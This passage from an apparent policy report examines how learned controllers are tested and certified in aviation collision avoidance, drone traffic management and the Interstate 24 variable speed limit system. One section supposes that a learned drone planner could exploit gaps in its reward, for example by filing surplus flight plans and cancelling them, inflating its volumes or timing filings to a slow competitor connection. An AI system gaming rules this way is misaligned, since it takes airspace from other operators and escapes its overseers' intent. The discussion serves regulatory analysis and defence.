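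The finding applies to the compressed prototype, and ACAS X itself still uses tables. Researchers continue to look for other ways to shrink those tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), for example, uses graphs of yes-or-no decisions, which can reproduce a table's entries exactly. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying neural networks will require new regulatory processes. The prototype's history is a reason to ask for closed-loop evidence about learned controllers in general, even when somebody has proved properties of the network.

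### Learned separation among many aircraft

Collision avoidance acts in roughly the last minute before a possible collision. Separation assurance acts earlier, keeping aircraft far enough apart that they seldom need collision avoidance. Air traffic controllers do most of the separation assurance today. Researchers have trained policies to do it for dense traffic of air taxis and similar aircraft, where many flights would need adjusting at once.

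Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, start from the premise that a policy trained for one airspace structure may fail in another, and that one trained for moderate traffic may become unsafe in dense traffic or too cautious in light traffic. They do not separately test these failures in earlier policies, but their results illustrate the problem.

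Once a second, each aircraft in the simulation can increase, reduce or hold its speed, in steps of 5 knots. The policy receives the aircraft's own speed and the relative position and movement of every other aircraft. It processes these with a transformer, a type of neural network that can handle a varying number of inputs. The reward favours flying near the desired speed when there is no conflict, and penalises predicted conflicts, lost separation and, most heavily, near collisions.

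The policy trained on about 75 days of simulated traffic, in which up to 20 aircraft flew along two routes that crossed at varying angles. Aziz and Wei then tested it on three layouts it had not encountered. They compared transformers with one, two and three layers and an earlier design based on attention, which is how a network weighs its inputs. The table gives the number of seconds that aircraft spent too close together, summed over all pairs and averaged across simulations.

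| Traffic layout | Earlier design | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes (training) | 2,191 | 1,016 | 1,874 | 899 |
| Three routes merging | 225 | 30 | 273 | 713 |
| Merging routes, then a crossing | 556 | 97 | 462 | 599 |
| Randomly generated routes | 1,486 | 1,569 | 2,002 | 1,654 |

The three-layer network performed best in the training layout, but where three routes merged, it did more than 20 times worse than the one-layer network. An examiner who saw only the training layout would have chosen the wrong policy. On random routes, the one-layer network lost separation for slightly longer than the earlier design but had fewer near collisions. Aziz and Wei attribute the weaker results there partly to aircraft being able to change only their speed.

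In the training layout, the one-layer network's time in lost separation also rose with traffic density, from 119 seconds with up to five aircraft to 4,060 seconds with eleven or more. Some increase is unavoidable because more aircraft form more pairs, but this 34-fold rise exceeds the roughly tenfold growth in pairs from five aircraft (10 pairs) to fifteen (105 pairs).

The one-layer network averaged 0.002 near collisions per simulation, or about one per 500 simulations. That is a good result for a research policy in deliberately difficult traffic, but the simulation assumed accurate positions and error-free communication. The tests also did not mix the policy with human-controlled aircraft or with policies from other developers. EUROCONTROL, by contrast, simulated ACAS Xa against TCAS as well as against itself, because aircraft using the two systems would share airspace for years.

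### Which parts of the precedent carry over

ACAS Xa is a fixed policy that gives the same costs for the same state, so different organisations can run identical encounters and compare their results. They can test a frozen neural network in the same way. An authority could also require a comparison with the system already in use, broken down by altitude or traffic density, because a good average can hide poor performance in some conditions.

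The explicit protocol may be the most useful part for other kinds of traffic. Two robotaxi companies could agree on who goes first through a narrow street without training their policies together. They could adopt a message with a fixed meaning and a tie-break, then prevent their learned policies from choosing any action the message rules out. An authority could test each company's vehicle in both roles, and with a partner that fails to comply, as EUROCONTROL did with aircraft.

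The small number of aircraft in each ACAS X encounter is harder to reproduce elsewhere. Each additional intruder would add its own altitude, vertical speed and time to the state. With 20 possible values for each variable, one more intruder would multiply 10 million states by 8,000, giving 80 billion. ACAS X can avoid this growth by treating intruders separately, since encounters with several at once are rare. Fewer than 1 per cent of observed resolution advisories involve two simultaneous intruders. EUROCONTROL relied on US simulations of such encounters instead of running European ones, partly because it had too few recordings to build a model. In a merging stream of air taxis, several aircraft would interact most of the time, and good results for pairs would not establish that the whole stream is safe.

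The encounter models used to test ACAS X carry over least to a separation policy. ACAS X intervenes so late and so seldom that analysts can record how aircraft come into conflict, remove the system's influence and reuse those encounters to test a new version. A separation policy affects traffic throughout the flight, so retraining it would make the old test encounters obsolete, as with the spacing controller for ten aircraft.

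The change in traffic also matters for the collision avoidance system that backs up the policy. Aziz and Wei assume that TCAS or ACAS X will step in if speed changes fail, which is sensible, since an independent system can catch errors in the learned one. But EUROCONTROL measured its risk ratios in traffic recorded mainly in 2015 and 2016, under human controllers. If a learned policy prevents the easy conflicts, and a higher proportion of the remaining ones involve three or four aircraft, ACAS X could perform worse than those ratios suggest, even with the same table.

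## Approving traffic services for drones

Drone traffic management (UTM) starts much earlier than collision avoidance. Operators send their flight plans to traffic services before take-off, and if two plans conflict, one operator changes its plan. This process, called strategic deconfliction, covers most of what air traffic controllers do for airliners.

*Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) describes two further layers of protection, which are tactical separation during flight and, as a last resort, onboard collision avoidance equipment. The tactical layer is still incomplete because UTM designs do not yet define the radio channel between drones, the message format, or how old a message may be before a drone should ignore it. Approval of drone traffic services therefore concentrates on the exchange of plans.

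### Two crossing flights

Most services exchange plans under ASTM F3548, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). The standard represents a flight as a series of four-dimensional volumes, each a block of airspace with a start and end time.

Suppose company A's drone will fly east at 200 feet and company B's will fly north at 220 feet, on routes that cross above a car park. The companies use different traffic services. A's service files its plan at 09:50, and B's service starts checking its own plan at 09:52.

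| At the crossing | A's plan | B's first plan | B's second plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitudes in the volume | 150–250 feet | 170–270 feet | 260–360 feet |
| Times in the volume | 10:04:00–10:05:30 | 10:05:00–10:06:30 | 10:05:00–10:06:30 |
| Conflict with A? | – | Yes | No |

Two volumes conflict if they share at least one point in space and their times overlap:

$$S_A \cap S_B \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad \max(t_A^{\text{start}}, t_B^{\text{start}}) < \min(t_A^{\text{end}}, t_B^{\text{end}}).$$

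B's first plan shares the altitudes from 170 to 250 feet with A's for the 30 seconds after 10:05:00.

B's service finds A's plan through a shared discovery service, which stores only each plan's approximate location and the contact details of the service managing it. B's service queries it for nearby plans, then requests the exact volumes from A's service. Because the discovery service uses a coarse map, it returns every plan that overlaps, along with some that are only close.

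The aviation authority decides which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If they may not, the flight planned first keeps its place, so B has to change. B could depart a minute later, but its planning software changes its altitude to 310 feet instead. When B's service files the new plan, it must include the version number of A's current plan to prove that it checked that version. If A has changed its plan in the meantime, the number is out of date and B's service has to check again.

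Conformance monitoring begins once the drones are in use. If a gust pushes A's drone out of its volume at 10:04:40, A's service marks the flight as nonconforming, adds a volume covering where the drone may go, and notifies B's service if B's flight is close enough to be affected. B's operator decides what to do. A's flight can return to normal if the drone gets back inside an agreed plan. If the drone stays outside too long, its flight becomes "contingent" and cannot return to normal before it ends.

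### What the standard measures

F3548 requires operators to draw their volumes so that the drone is inside them for at least 95 per cent of its flight time. On a ten-minute flight, the drone can spend up to 30 seconds outside them. A separate service checks each operator's record over many flights, since repeated failures may mean that the volumes are too small for the drone. Some deadlines for sending messages have a similar threshold. In *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from the drone company DroneUp, Lamprecht quotes a rule that 95 per cent of the time, a service must report certain conflicts to its user within a set number of seconds.

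ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes mid-air collisions between participating drones roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The benefit depends mainly on how often drones deviate from their flight plans and how many operators take part. Operators need other protection against nonparticipating aircraft, such as a helicopter or a hobbyist's drone.

Even for participants, plans that do not overlap may be too close together. B's second plan is only ten feet above A's, and F3548 allows it. *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, a NASA report (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2024), calculates how such gaps affect collision risk. It assumes that each drone's position follows a normal distribution, with 95 per cent of the distribution inside the drone's planned volume. For two parallel volumes side by side with no gap, the estimated risk was 3.5 collisions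 per million flight hours. A gap of 100 feet reduced this to about one per billion. For two volumes at an acute angle, a gap of 500 feet reduced the risk only about fourfold.

Xue and colleagues therefore propose replacing the ban on overlaps with a requirement that drones stay far enough apart, in space or time, to meet a target level of safety. They also want operators to show how their drones' positions are distributed, because the 95 per cent rule does not limit how far a drone may stray in the remaining 5 per cent.

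### Testing services built by different companies

Two services can each follow the standard as their engineers understand it and still misread each other's messages. One might treat an altitude as height above the ground while the other treats it as height above sea level, and both would miss a conflict. Interoperability tests check for such mistakes before customers' drones depend on the services.

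InterUSS, an open-source project, provides automated tests for F3548. A test program can send one service a request to plan a flight, send another a request to plan a conflicting one, and check that the second refuses. Other checks cover access, for example whether a service with valid credentials can file a plan. The test report marks each check separately, including those not tested, so an authority can see how much of the standard a result covers. *2024 uncrewed operations have arrived* (2024), from CANSO, the association of air navigation providers, reported that several companies in the Dallas area had completed the tests.

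A pass is good evidence that services interpret messages the same way and respond correctly in the scripted cases. It is weaker evidence of how they will perform in heavy traffic, because services that work correctly can still slow one another down. In *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, a study at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Jessen (2025) simulated two services with a total of 40 planned flights. A sudden airspace restriction forced the services to replan all 40. Whenever the shared airspace information changed during a check, the service had to start again, up to five times.

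When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the 95th percentile of conflict-check times approached 30 seconds. Another drone already in the air had drifted from its plan and had 60 seconds to get a new one before declaring a contingency. The conflict check alone could take half that time, leaving the rest for finding a route, getting the operator to accept it and sending it to the drone.

### The Dallas approvals

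The United States has been approving these services without a dedicated regulation. In 2023, the FAA added collisions between drones to its policy on drone safety risks, as companies began to serve overlapping suburbs north of Dallas. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, which summarizes a Virginia Tech report, describes the interim route, the Near-Term Approvals Process. ANRA Technologies, DroneUp, Wing and Zipline received FAA letters accepting their use of UTM in shared airspace. Participants sign an agreement on data sharing and governance. The FAA limited the Dallas evaluation to uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet above the ground.

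Wing and its competitor Flytrex reported no airspace conflicts while making about 8,000 deliveries in two shared areas in January and February 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026). They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and daily flights more than tripled between the two months.

This is good evidence that competitors can run the exchange every day, but weaker evidence about collision risk. If an airspace conflict means two overlapping plans, as in F3548, software that works correctly should produce none. Even if the companies were counting dangerous encounters, and the flights were independent, zero in 8,000 flights would rule out with 95 per cent confidence only rates above about one in 2,700. The published figures also omit how often each company had to delay, reroute or cancel a flight to avoid the other.

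The rules for sharing the airspace are already changing. Lamprecht's draft describes a new version of the Dallas-style service agreement with two priority levels, which DroneUp had to support by 6 March 2026. To use the higher level, an operator must submit a justification to a committee that oversees the shared airspace. High-priority plans may then conflict with low-priority ones, even if the low-priority drone is already flying. Partners had asked for a way to track the effects in their monthly reports, but according to the draft, no updated template existed yet.

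### Parts 108 and 146

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed two regulations to replace these case-by-case arrangements. Part 108 would govern drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, and Part 146 would govern the companies that supply these drones with automated data services, including strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* explains that a provider would need an FAA certificate and a separate authorisation for each service. An operator could supply its own service, but would need the same approval.

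Certification would give the FAA direct authority over service providers, which it now oversees mainly through the approvals it gives operators. Amit Ganjoo of ANRA, which sells such services, calls Part 146 "the missing regulatory link for UTM" in Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*.

Neither regulation is final. The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). It missed Congress's deadline of 7 December, and the rule was still under review on the morning of 8 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). In response, the drone industry's association, AUVSI, urged the government to publish both parts. The final text is not public and may differ from the proposal.

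The proposal's most disputed provision concerns aircraft outside the plan exchange. It would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or in the busiest controlled airspace. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. The FAA reopened comments on this subject in January 2026.

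### U-space

The European Union has regulated drone traffic services under Implementing Regulation 2021/664 since January 2023. A member state designates a block of airspace as U-space, and drone operators flying there must use a certified service provider. The provider must offer flight authorisation, remote identification, and information on airspace restrictions and nearby traffic. The member state decides whether to require conformance monitoring as well.

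Flight authorisation provides strategic deconfliction. *Integrating Vertidrome Management Tasks into U-space* (2023) explains that the provider checks a proposed flight against those already authorised, generally before take-off. Police, rescue and similar special operations take priority, and the provider handles requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. The law therefore sets the basic priority rule, whereas F3548 leaves it to each authority.

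The two systems may still use much of the same software. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management* notes that the U-space guidance identifies F3548 as a possible means of compliance. But a European certificate covers more than the message exchange, since the provider must also show that its organisation can run the service safely. Part 146 would bring the United States closer to this model.

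### Replacing the planner

In the example, B's planner chose to climb instead of wait. An engineer might have written the rule for that choice, but B could replace that rule with a learned policy, trained in simulation with a reward for early deliveries and a penalty for rejected plans. The messages to A's service would look the same, and most of the requirements would still work.

| Requirement | Still works with a learned planner? | What it does not measure |
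|---|---|---|
| Plans of equal priority must not overlap | Yes, the service compares the volumes | How long the other operator waits |
| The service must use current plan versions | Yes, the version numbers show this | How often other services must repeat their checks |
| The drone must spend 95 per cent of its flight inside the volume | Yes, position reports show this | Whether the volume is larger than necessary |
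| The first-planned flight keeps its place | Yes | Whether the operator filed early to keep others out |
| High priority needs a justification (US shared airspace) | Yes, if the service enforces it | How many flights are displaced |

The right-hand column matters because a learned planner will exploit whatever its reward leaves out. The first-planned rule gives an advantage to whoever files first. If cancelling carries no penalty, the planner could learn to file flights for lunch orders that customers have not yet placed, then cancel the surplus. Suppose B files 100 plans for the half hour after noon and flies 40. A's service receives 100 valid plans and routes its own drones around all of them.

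A planner penalised for leaving its volumes could also learn to make them very large. F3548 says volumes are meant to be no larger than necessary, but only in its conceptual overview, which contains no requirements. The 95 per cent rule sets a minimum size but no maximum.

Repeated replanning could do more immediate harm. A planner that files a change whenever it finds a slightly shorter route makes other services repeat their checks. If several companies use similar planners, one change may prompt another, producing the congestion that Jessen simulated even without an airspace restriction to trigger it. Jessen's services used a simple fixed check and did not reroute flights, so the size of this effect with learned planners is unknown.

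A faster connection can also give a service an advantage. In Jessen's simulation, one service's flight was always rejected under normal conditions, but its chance of acceptance rose as the competing service's connection slowed. A human programmer could exploit this weakness, but a learned planner could learn which moments favour its own connection and the company may not know it is happening.

F3548 deliberately sets no requirements for fairness, but it does require services to keep logs that can inform future fairness requirements. An authority could use those logs to calculate each operator's average delay, the share of its plans it cancels, and the number of rechecks it causes for others. Wing (2020) explained that the working group had put off priority, negotiation and fairness to a later version, and the planned revision of the standard covers all three. Negotiation would make a learned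 planner's strategy matter more, because the planner could learn how to bargain as well as when to file.

### The case for leaving the planner free

F3548 states that the method a service uses to find a route "does not need to be prescribed and should allow for innovation". The best argument for this is that checking a plan is much easier than producing one. A planner may weigh wind, battery charge, noise and hundreds of other flights, but the conflict check only has to compare volumes. If a learned planner proposes a route through another company's volume, the check rejects it, whatever went wrong inside the network. A company can also retrain its planner without asking the authority to examine the new parameters, as long as the check stays the same.

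*SkyTrakx* (2020), a toolkit for simulating and verifying drone traffic protocols, presents a protocol whose guarantees depend on aircraft staying inside their declared volumes. If a learned planner plans a turn tighter than the drone can fly, the drone would break that assumption even though the plan passed the conflict check. An authority can require a separate test of whether the drone can fly the plan, using its measured performance in wind. The conflict check must also remain outside the learned system, so that training cannot change it.

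Buffers are harder to leave to the planner. A policy rewarded for short routes will tend to plan them as close to other volumes as the rules allow, which could make the parallel, touching volumes in the NASA calculation much more common. Every plan would still pass the same check, but the collision risk would rise and ASTM's estimate of the safety benefit would no longer hold. The distance rule that Xue and colleagues propose would largely solve this problem, since the service could enforce it on every plan, however it was produced.

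With such a rule, approving the protocol and leaving the planner's design unregulated is a sound way to prevent collisions between participating drones. This approach is less convincing for access to the airspace, because the harm there comes from a pattern across many valid plans, which no check on a single plan can detect. An authority could still leave the planner's design unregulated, but it would need to limit cancellations, delay and replanning, and enforce those limits against the company that files the plans.

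## Fixed limits around a learned controller: speed signs on Interstate 24

Tennessee puts fixed rules around the learned policy that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville, much as a drone service would put a conflict check around a learned planner. The policy has set limits on 17 miles of the road since 8 March 2024, and the road carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. It runs in 67 controllers, one for each overhead gantry, with 34 serving westbound traffic towards the city and 33 serving eastbound traffic.

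### Inputs and reward

The gantries stand about half a mile apart. Every 30 seconds the controllers choose their limits one after another, starting with the one farthest downstream, so that each can use its downstream neighbour's choice. They use radar readings averaged over 90 seconds to reduce noise. Where several radars could serve a sign, the software uses the one with the highest occupancy. If occupancy is high at all of them or low at all of them, it uses the one with the slowest traffic instead.

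Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, combined three terms in the reward:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{adapt}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{step}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{mobility}}.$$

The first term is −10 when traffic moves at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30 mph. The second subtracts 2 points for every 10 mph of difference when a sign's limit is more than 10 mph above the limit on the next sign downstream, and it rewards an orderly slowdown. The third rises from 0 in stationary traffic to 1 at 70 mph.

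Suppose traffic is moving at 20 mph and the next sign downstream shows 30. A controller that posts 70 loses 2 points on the first term and 2.4 on the second. Free-flowing traffic earns 0.5 per step from the third term, so this one display cancels the reward from nearly nine steps of free flow. None of the terms measures crashes, which the designers expected smoother slowing to prevent.

### Training and transfer to the road

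The simulator reproduced seven miles of the road, with eight active controllers upstream of a busy entrance ramp. Traffic was heavy for an hour, then fell by half. Only 5 per cent of simulated drivers obeyed the signs, because the researchers expected low compliance in Tennessee. Training took about 12.5 hours on one desktop computer.

The policy was then tested in a simulation of 17 miles of road with 34 controllers, in which 5, 50 or 100 per cent of drivers obeyed the signs. It smoothed out speed differences about as well as the hand-written algorithm then in use on the road, and its longest queues were 14 to 59 per cent shorter. Queues were shorter still with no speed control. The simulation therefore gave reason to expect less delay than under the old algorithm, but no reason to expect fewer crashes.

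*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared samples of what the controllers observe in simulation and on the road. The simulated samples differed from the real ones more than the real ones differed from one day to another.

The state transport department, which owns the road, set the system's requirements. It wanted the same limit in every lane, and limits close to actual traffic speeds so that it could explain them to drivers. From January 2024 until the launch, the policy computed limits from live data without displaying them. This tested the policy's responses to real traffic but not its effect on that traffic. According to Zhang and colleagues, each software release undergoes about a month of testing at Vanderbilt University, which developed the policy. The team then runs the release with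 the department's traffic management software and checks it against a list of expected responses. Sixteen releases had gone through this process by December 2024. The tests Zhang and colleagues describe cover behaviour and compatibility but do not set a maximum crash risk.

The public record is unclear on whether the installed policy is still learning. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) describes the system as "now learning from real-world scenarios", but the Vanderbilt papers describe a policy trained in simulation and then installed, with training on recorded road data as a possible future step. If the department's description is literally true, the policy now in use may differ from the one in the published tests.

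### The guards in order

The first rule, invalid action masking, applies before the policy chooses. The software removes every limit more than 10 mph above the next sign downstream, the largest step that the national manual allows in a slowdown. If sign i−1 is the next one downstream, the permitted limits for sign i are

$$\{a : a \le a_{i-1} + 10\}.$$

The reward makes larger steps less likely but doesn't prevent them. In simulations where every driver obeyed the signs, the policy broke the rule about twice in a three-hour run of roughly 6,000 decisions without the mask, and never with it. The Interstate 24 system makes about 193,000 decisions a day, so the same unmasked rate would produce about 60 violations daily.

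The next step, speed matching, corrects only choices of 30 and 70 mph. If the policy chooses 30, the guard substitutes the measured traffic speed, rounded up to a multiple of 10 and capped at 10 mph above the downstream sign. If the policy chooses 70 while occupancy is high, the guard substitutes the rounded speed. The result becomes an input for the next sign upstream.

The third guard lowers any limit that exceeds the local maximum (55 or 65 in places) or a lower maximum that operators have set for roadworks. The fourth corrects any "bounce", where a single sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbours, by lowering that sign's limit to the higher of the neighbours' limits. Finally, the department's own software checks the limits again and posts them.

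In the two cases below, the next sign downstream shows 40 and the local maximum is 70.

| Stage | Traffic at 47 mph, upstream sign shows 60 | Traffic at 43 mph, upstream sign shows 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Removes 60 and 70; the policy chooses 50 | Removes 60 and 70; the policy chooses 30 |
| Speed matching | Leaves 50 alone | Raises 30 to 50 |
| Local maximum | No change | No change |
| Bounce correction | No change | Lowers 50 to 40 |
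| Posted limit | 50 | 40 |

In the second case, a guard raised a cautious limit. Speed matching mainly protects the signs' credibility, since drivers who often see signs showing 30 above faster traffic may stop believing them. The bounce rule also differs between publications. The 2024 paper uses the lower of the two neighbouring limits, which would give 30 here instead of 40. An examiner would need to find out which version runs on the road, and could start with the developers' published code.

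### How often the guards intervene

The system made about 35 million decisions affecting 28 million trips in its first six months. Vanderbilt University's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports totals of 70 million decisions and 55 million trips after a year. The developers report that the policy was in control up to 98 per cent of the time. The table breaks this down for signs with a maximum of 70 mph.

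| Direction and time | Policy's choice posted unchanged | Changed by speed matching | Changed by bounce correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Westbound, peak | 93.0% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Eastbound, all day | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Eastbound, peak | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% |

The daily figures include many quiet hours when 70 mph is clearly the right limit. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed about one decision in seven. Some of those corrections probably occur because training rewards a 30 mph limit whenever traffic moves at 35 mph or less, but speed matching can raise that limit to 40 when traffic is moving at 33. The figures also count a masked choice as the policy's own, so they do not show how often the policy would have chosen a forbidden limit without the mask.

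Staying within the rules is only weak evidence that a controller is useful, so Zhang and colleagues also measured whether drivers received a warning in time. They used camera recordings from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 and simulated cars moving with the recorded traffic. If a car was about to meet traffic slower than 30 mph before the next gantry, the sign should have shown 30. The learned policy did so 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent for the hand-written algorithm, which ran on the same data without controlling the signs. The false-warning rate was under 2 per cent for both.

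When the researchers scored the policy against the radar data it uses as input, its success rate rose to 98.0 per cent. The radar averages had smoothed out short slowdowns that the cameras recorded. An examiner who evaluates a controller using its own sensor data will not see events that the data leaves out.

### What happened to crashes

The preliminary crash analysis compared the year before 20 June 2023 with the year after. It counted signs as "active" when they showed less than the maximum limit. For the earlier year, the researchers ran old radar data through the algorithm to estimate when signs would have been active.

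| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The reported 26 per cent fall appears to come from adding the 14 per cent fall to the 12 per cent rise at times when the signs showed the normal limit. The reasoning is that signs showing the normal limit cannot prevent crashes, so the rise indicates how crashes would have changed anyway. The comparison is sensible, but the total number of crashes hardly changed.

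The comparison also provides little evidence about the learned policy. The signs went into service on 20 June 2023 under hand-written rules, and the learned policy controlled them for only the last 104 days, or 28 per cent, of the year studied. Zhang and colleagues combined the two periods to enlarge the sample and avoid seasonal effects.

Even so, the sample is small. The monthly rates imply about 221 crashes with signs active before and 190 after. If crashes are treated as independent, the relative fall is about 24 per cent after adjusting for the rise at inactive times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 41 per cent. Traffic grew by 6.6 per cent, which would tend to hide a benefit. The rates are also per month, not per hour of active signs, which could bias the comparison in either direction. For example, an algorithm that lowered the limits less often would move crashes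 from the first row to the second without making anyone safer.

Two later evaluations used more crashes. The Tennessee Department of Transportation compared each phase separately with the same months of earlier years. Under hand-written rules, primary crashes fell by 18 per cent in the first three months of the signs and by 1 per cent the following winter. They fell by 16 per cent under the learned policy from March to December 2024. In that last phase, rear-end crashes fell from 662 to 510. Serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30, too small a change to interpret, and the estimated cost of crashes rose by 14 per cent.

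The timing of the fall is consistent with the learned policy having helped, but a similar fall occurred in the first phase, without the policy. The last phase was also compared with 2021 and 2022, before the state had installed the signs, lane-closure signals and better radar. The crash records are incomplete. Over about five months, the traffic management centre logged only 56 per cent of the crashes that cameras detected on part of the corridor.

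Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, used three other Nashville motorway sections to estimate how many crashes would have occurred without the signs. They found 14 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than predicted. They also report an 18.1 per cent fall in suspected serious-injury crashes, but their table is inconsistent. A fall of that size would mean 24 such crashes after the signs were installed, but the table lists 34, which would be 16 per cent more than predicted.

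Their count of secondary crashes fell 18 per cent, from 213 in the two years before the signs to 174 in the two years after, much less than the preliminary 50 per cent. The yearly counts, from July to June, were 116 and 97 before the signs, then 78 and 96 after. The count of 96 comes from the first full year under the learned policy and nearly equals the 97 in the last year without any signs. Year-to-year variation could explain the similarity, but these counts don't support the idea that the learned policy halved secondary crashes.

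Speed signs elsewhere have produced similar benefits. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports 22 per cent lower rates of fatal and injury crashes in Virginia, and 9 per cent lower rates of rear-end crashes. On Interstate 24, the signs and lane signals together probably reduced rear-end crashes, but it is unknown whether the learned policy prevents more of them than the old rules. In the title of *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation nevertheless credits the AI system with a 14 per cent reduction.

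Tennessee could settle the question by alternating the two algorithms weekly. It ruled out switching the system off for evaluation because drivers would lose the benefit, but alternating would keep the signs working throughout. At the 2024 crash rate, detecting a 10 per cent difference would take about two years.

### Run-time assurance

The Interstate 24 guards are a partial form of run-time assurance. The full version has a monitor, a switch that overrides the complex controller under defined conditions, and a fallback simple enough to verify by conventional methods. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017, is the aviation standard for this arrangement. It lets a developer concentrate the most demanding verification on these three parts.

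The switching rule has to leave the fallback enough room to stop. If a learned controller flies a drone towards the edge of its permitted airspace, the monitor must switch to the fallback at least one stopping distance from the edge. The formula for that distance is the same as for a braking car, with the switching time in place of the driver's reaction time. At 15 metres per second, with half a second to switch and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the distance is 45 metres. The guarantee holds only if the drone brakes at least as hard as assumed. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 64 metres, so a drone that switches at 45 metres overshoots the edge by about 19.

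Traffic signals have used the same idea for decades. The conflict monitor in a signal cabinet holds a list of the movements that may have green together, usually set on a physical card. It measures the voltages going to the lamps and compares them with the list. If two conflicting greens persist for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and sets the signals to flash, normally until a technician resets the monitor. Because it measures the lamp circuits instead of reading the controller's commands, it also detects wiring faults.

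The guards on Interstate 24 are less independent. They run in the same software as the policy and use the same radar. They correct single outputs, and there is no fallback that takes over the whole road. If a faulty sensor reported light traffic moving at 65 mph when cars were actually stopped in a queue, the policy would probably choose 70 mph and speed matching would accept it. The final check in the department's software is separate from the policy, but it would need another source of traffic data to catch this fault.

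### What fixed limits guarantee

A mask can guarantee that the policy never selects a forbidden speed limit, whatever the policy has learned. The guarantee still holds after retraining, and an engineer can verify it by reading a few lines of code. It also covers a whole row of signs, because the row obeys the rule if each sign obeys it relative to the next.

The engineer has to check the property after the last guard. Suppose the policy chooses 70 mph for two neighbouring signs and the third guard lowers the downstream sign to its local maximum of 55 mph. Drivers then meet a 15 mph drop that the mask would have blocked.

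The 10 mph rule applies to the signs at each moment, so it may also fail to protect a driver who passes them at different times. At 70 mph, a driver takes 26 seconds to cover the half mile between gantries. The driver might pass one gantry when it and the next both show 70. Ten seconds later, the two signs change to 40 and 30. The driver then reaches the second gantry and sees a limit 40 mph lower than the last one, even though the signs obeyed the rule throughout. None of the four constraints prevents this, and the simulated controllers did sometimes go from 70 to 30 in one step. Another rule could make each sign step down gradually, but that would delay the warning when a crash suddenly blocks the road.

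The missed warnings in the camera study also resulted from permitted commands. In one case, a sign showed 50 mph to a car that then met traffic moving at less than 10 mph. A long series of commands can also cause harm, even if each is reasonable by itself. The Tennessee Department of Transportation describes an earlier traffic management system on Long Island that sent drivers to whichever road was less busy. That road filled up, the traffic returned to the first one, and the swings became so severe that engineers had to correct them before the evaluation could continue.

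### Extending the list of forbidden commands

Defenders of fixed limits can reply that most of the serious hazards on this road are commands that a rule can forbid. A sign has only five possible outputs, and drivers still control their own cars. The worst displays, such as a high limit above a queue or a large drop between neighbouring signs, are easy to list. When testing reveals another, engineers can add a rule without retraining the policy. The argument is even stronger at a junction, because the conflict monitor already stops the worst display from lasting.

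The reply is largely right for speed signs, although the current list of rules has a gap. Speed matching does not apply to choices of 40, 50 or 60 mph, so a sign could show 60 above crawling traffic if the next one downstream showed 50. In the simulations, the masked policy failed to show 30 in slow traffic an average of 17 to 31 times per three-hour run. A rule against showing more than 40 when the sensor measures less than 25 mph would remove the worst of these cases.

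But each new rule leaves the policy less to decide. With enough rules, Tennessee would be using a hand-written algorithm again, and it could lose the earlier warnings that are the best evidence for the learned policy.

Some unwanted effects also occur without any forbidden command. Gu and Han found that after the signs were installed, peak congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They attribute this to the signs' cautious settings, though traffic also grew. No single posted limit caused that delay, so a guard that checks limits one at a time cannot prevent it. The department would have to set a target for delay along the whole road and adjust the policy when delay exceeds it. The problem is harder for safety filters that cover many vehicles, because vehicles, unlike signs, can collide with one another.

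## Whether individually approved vehicles make a safe fleet

Approving vehicles one at a time depends on an argument that regulators seldom spell out. The argument is that each approved vehicle is safe in the traffic in which its maker tested it, and that this traffic resembles the traffic the vehicle will meet in service, so traffic made up of approved vehicles is safe.

The claim about each vehicle's own tests is the best supported, because simulations, test tracks and road trials all produce evidence for it. But that evidence mostly concerns collisions involving the vehicle under test. A vehicle can do something that is harmless on its own but dangerous when 20 others repeat it. The claim that test traffic resembles real traffic can become false after approval, because the approved vehicles become part of the traffic.

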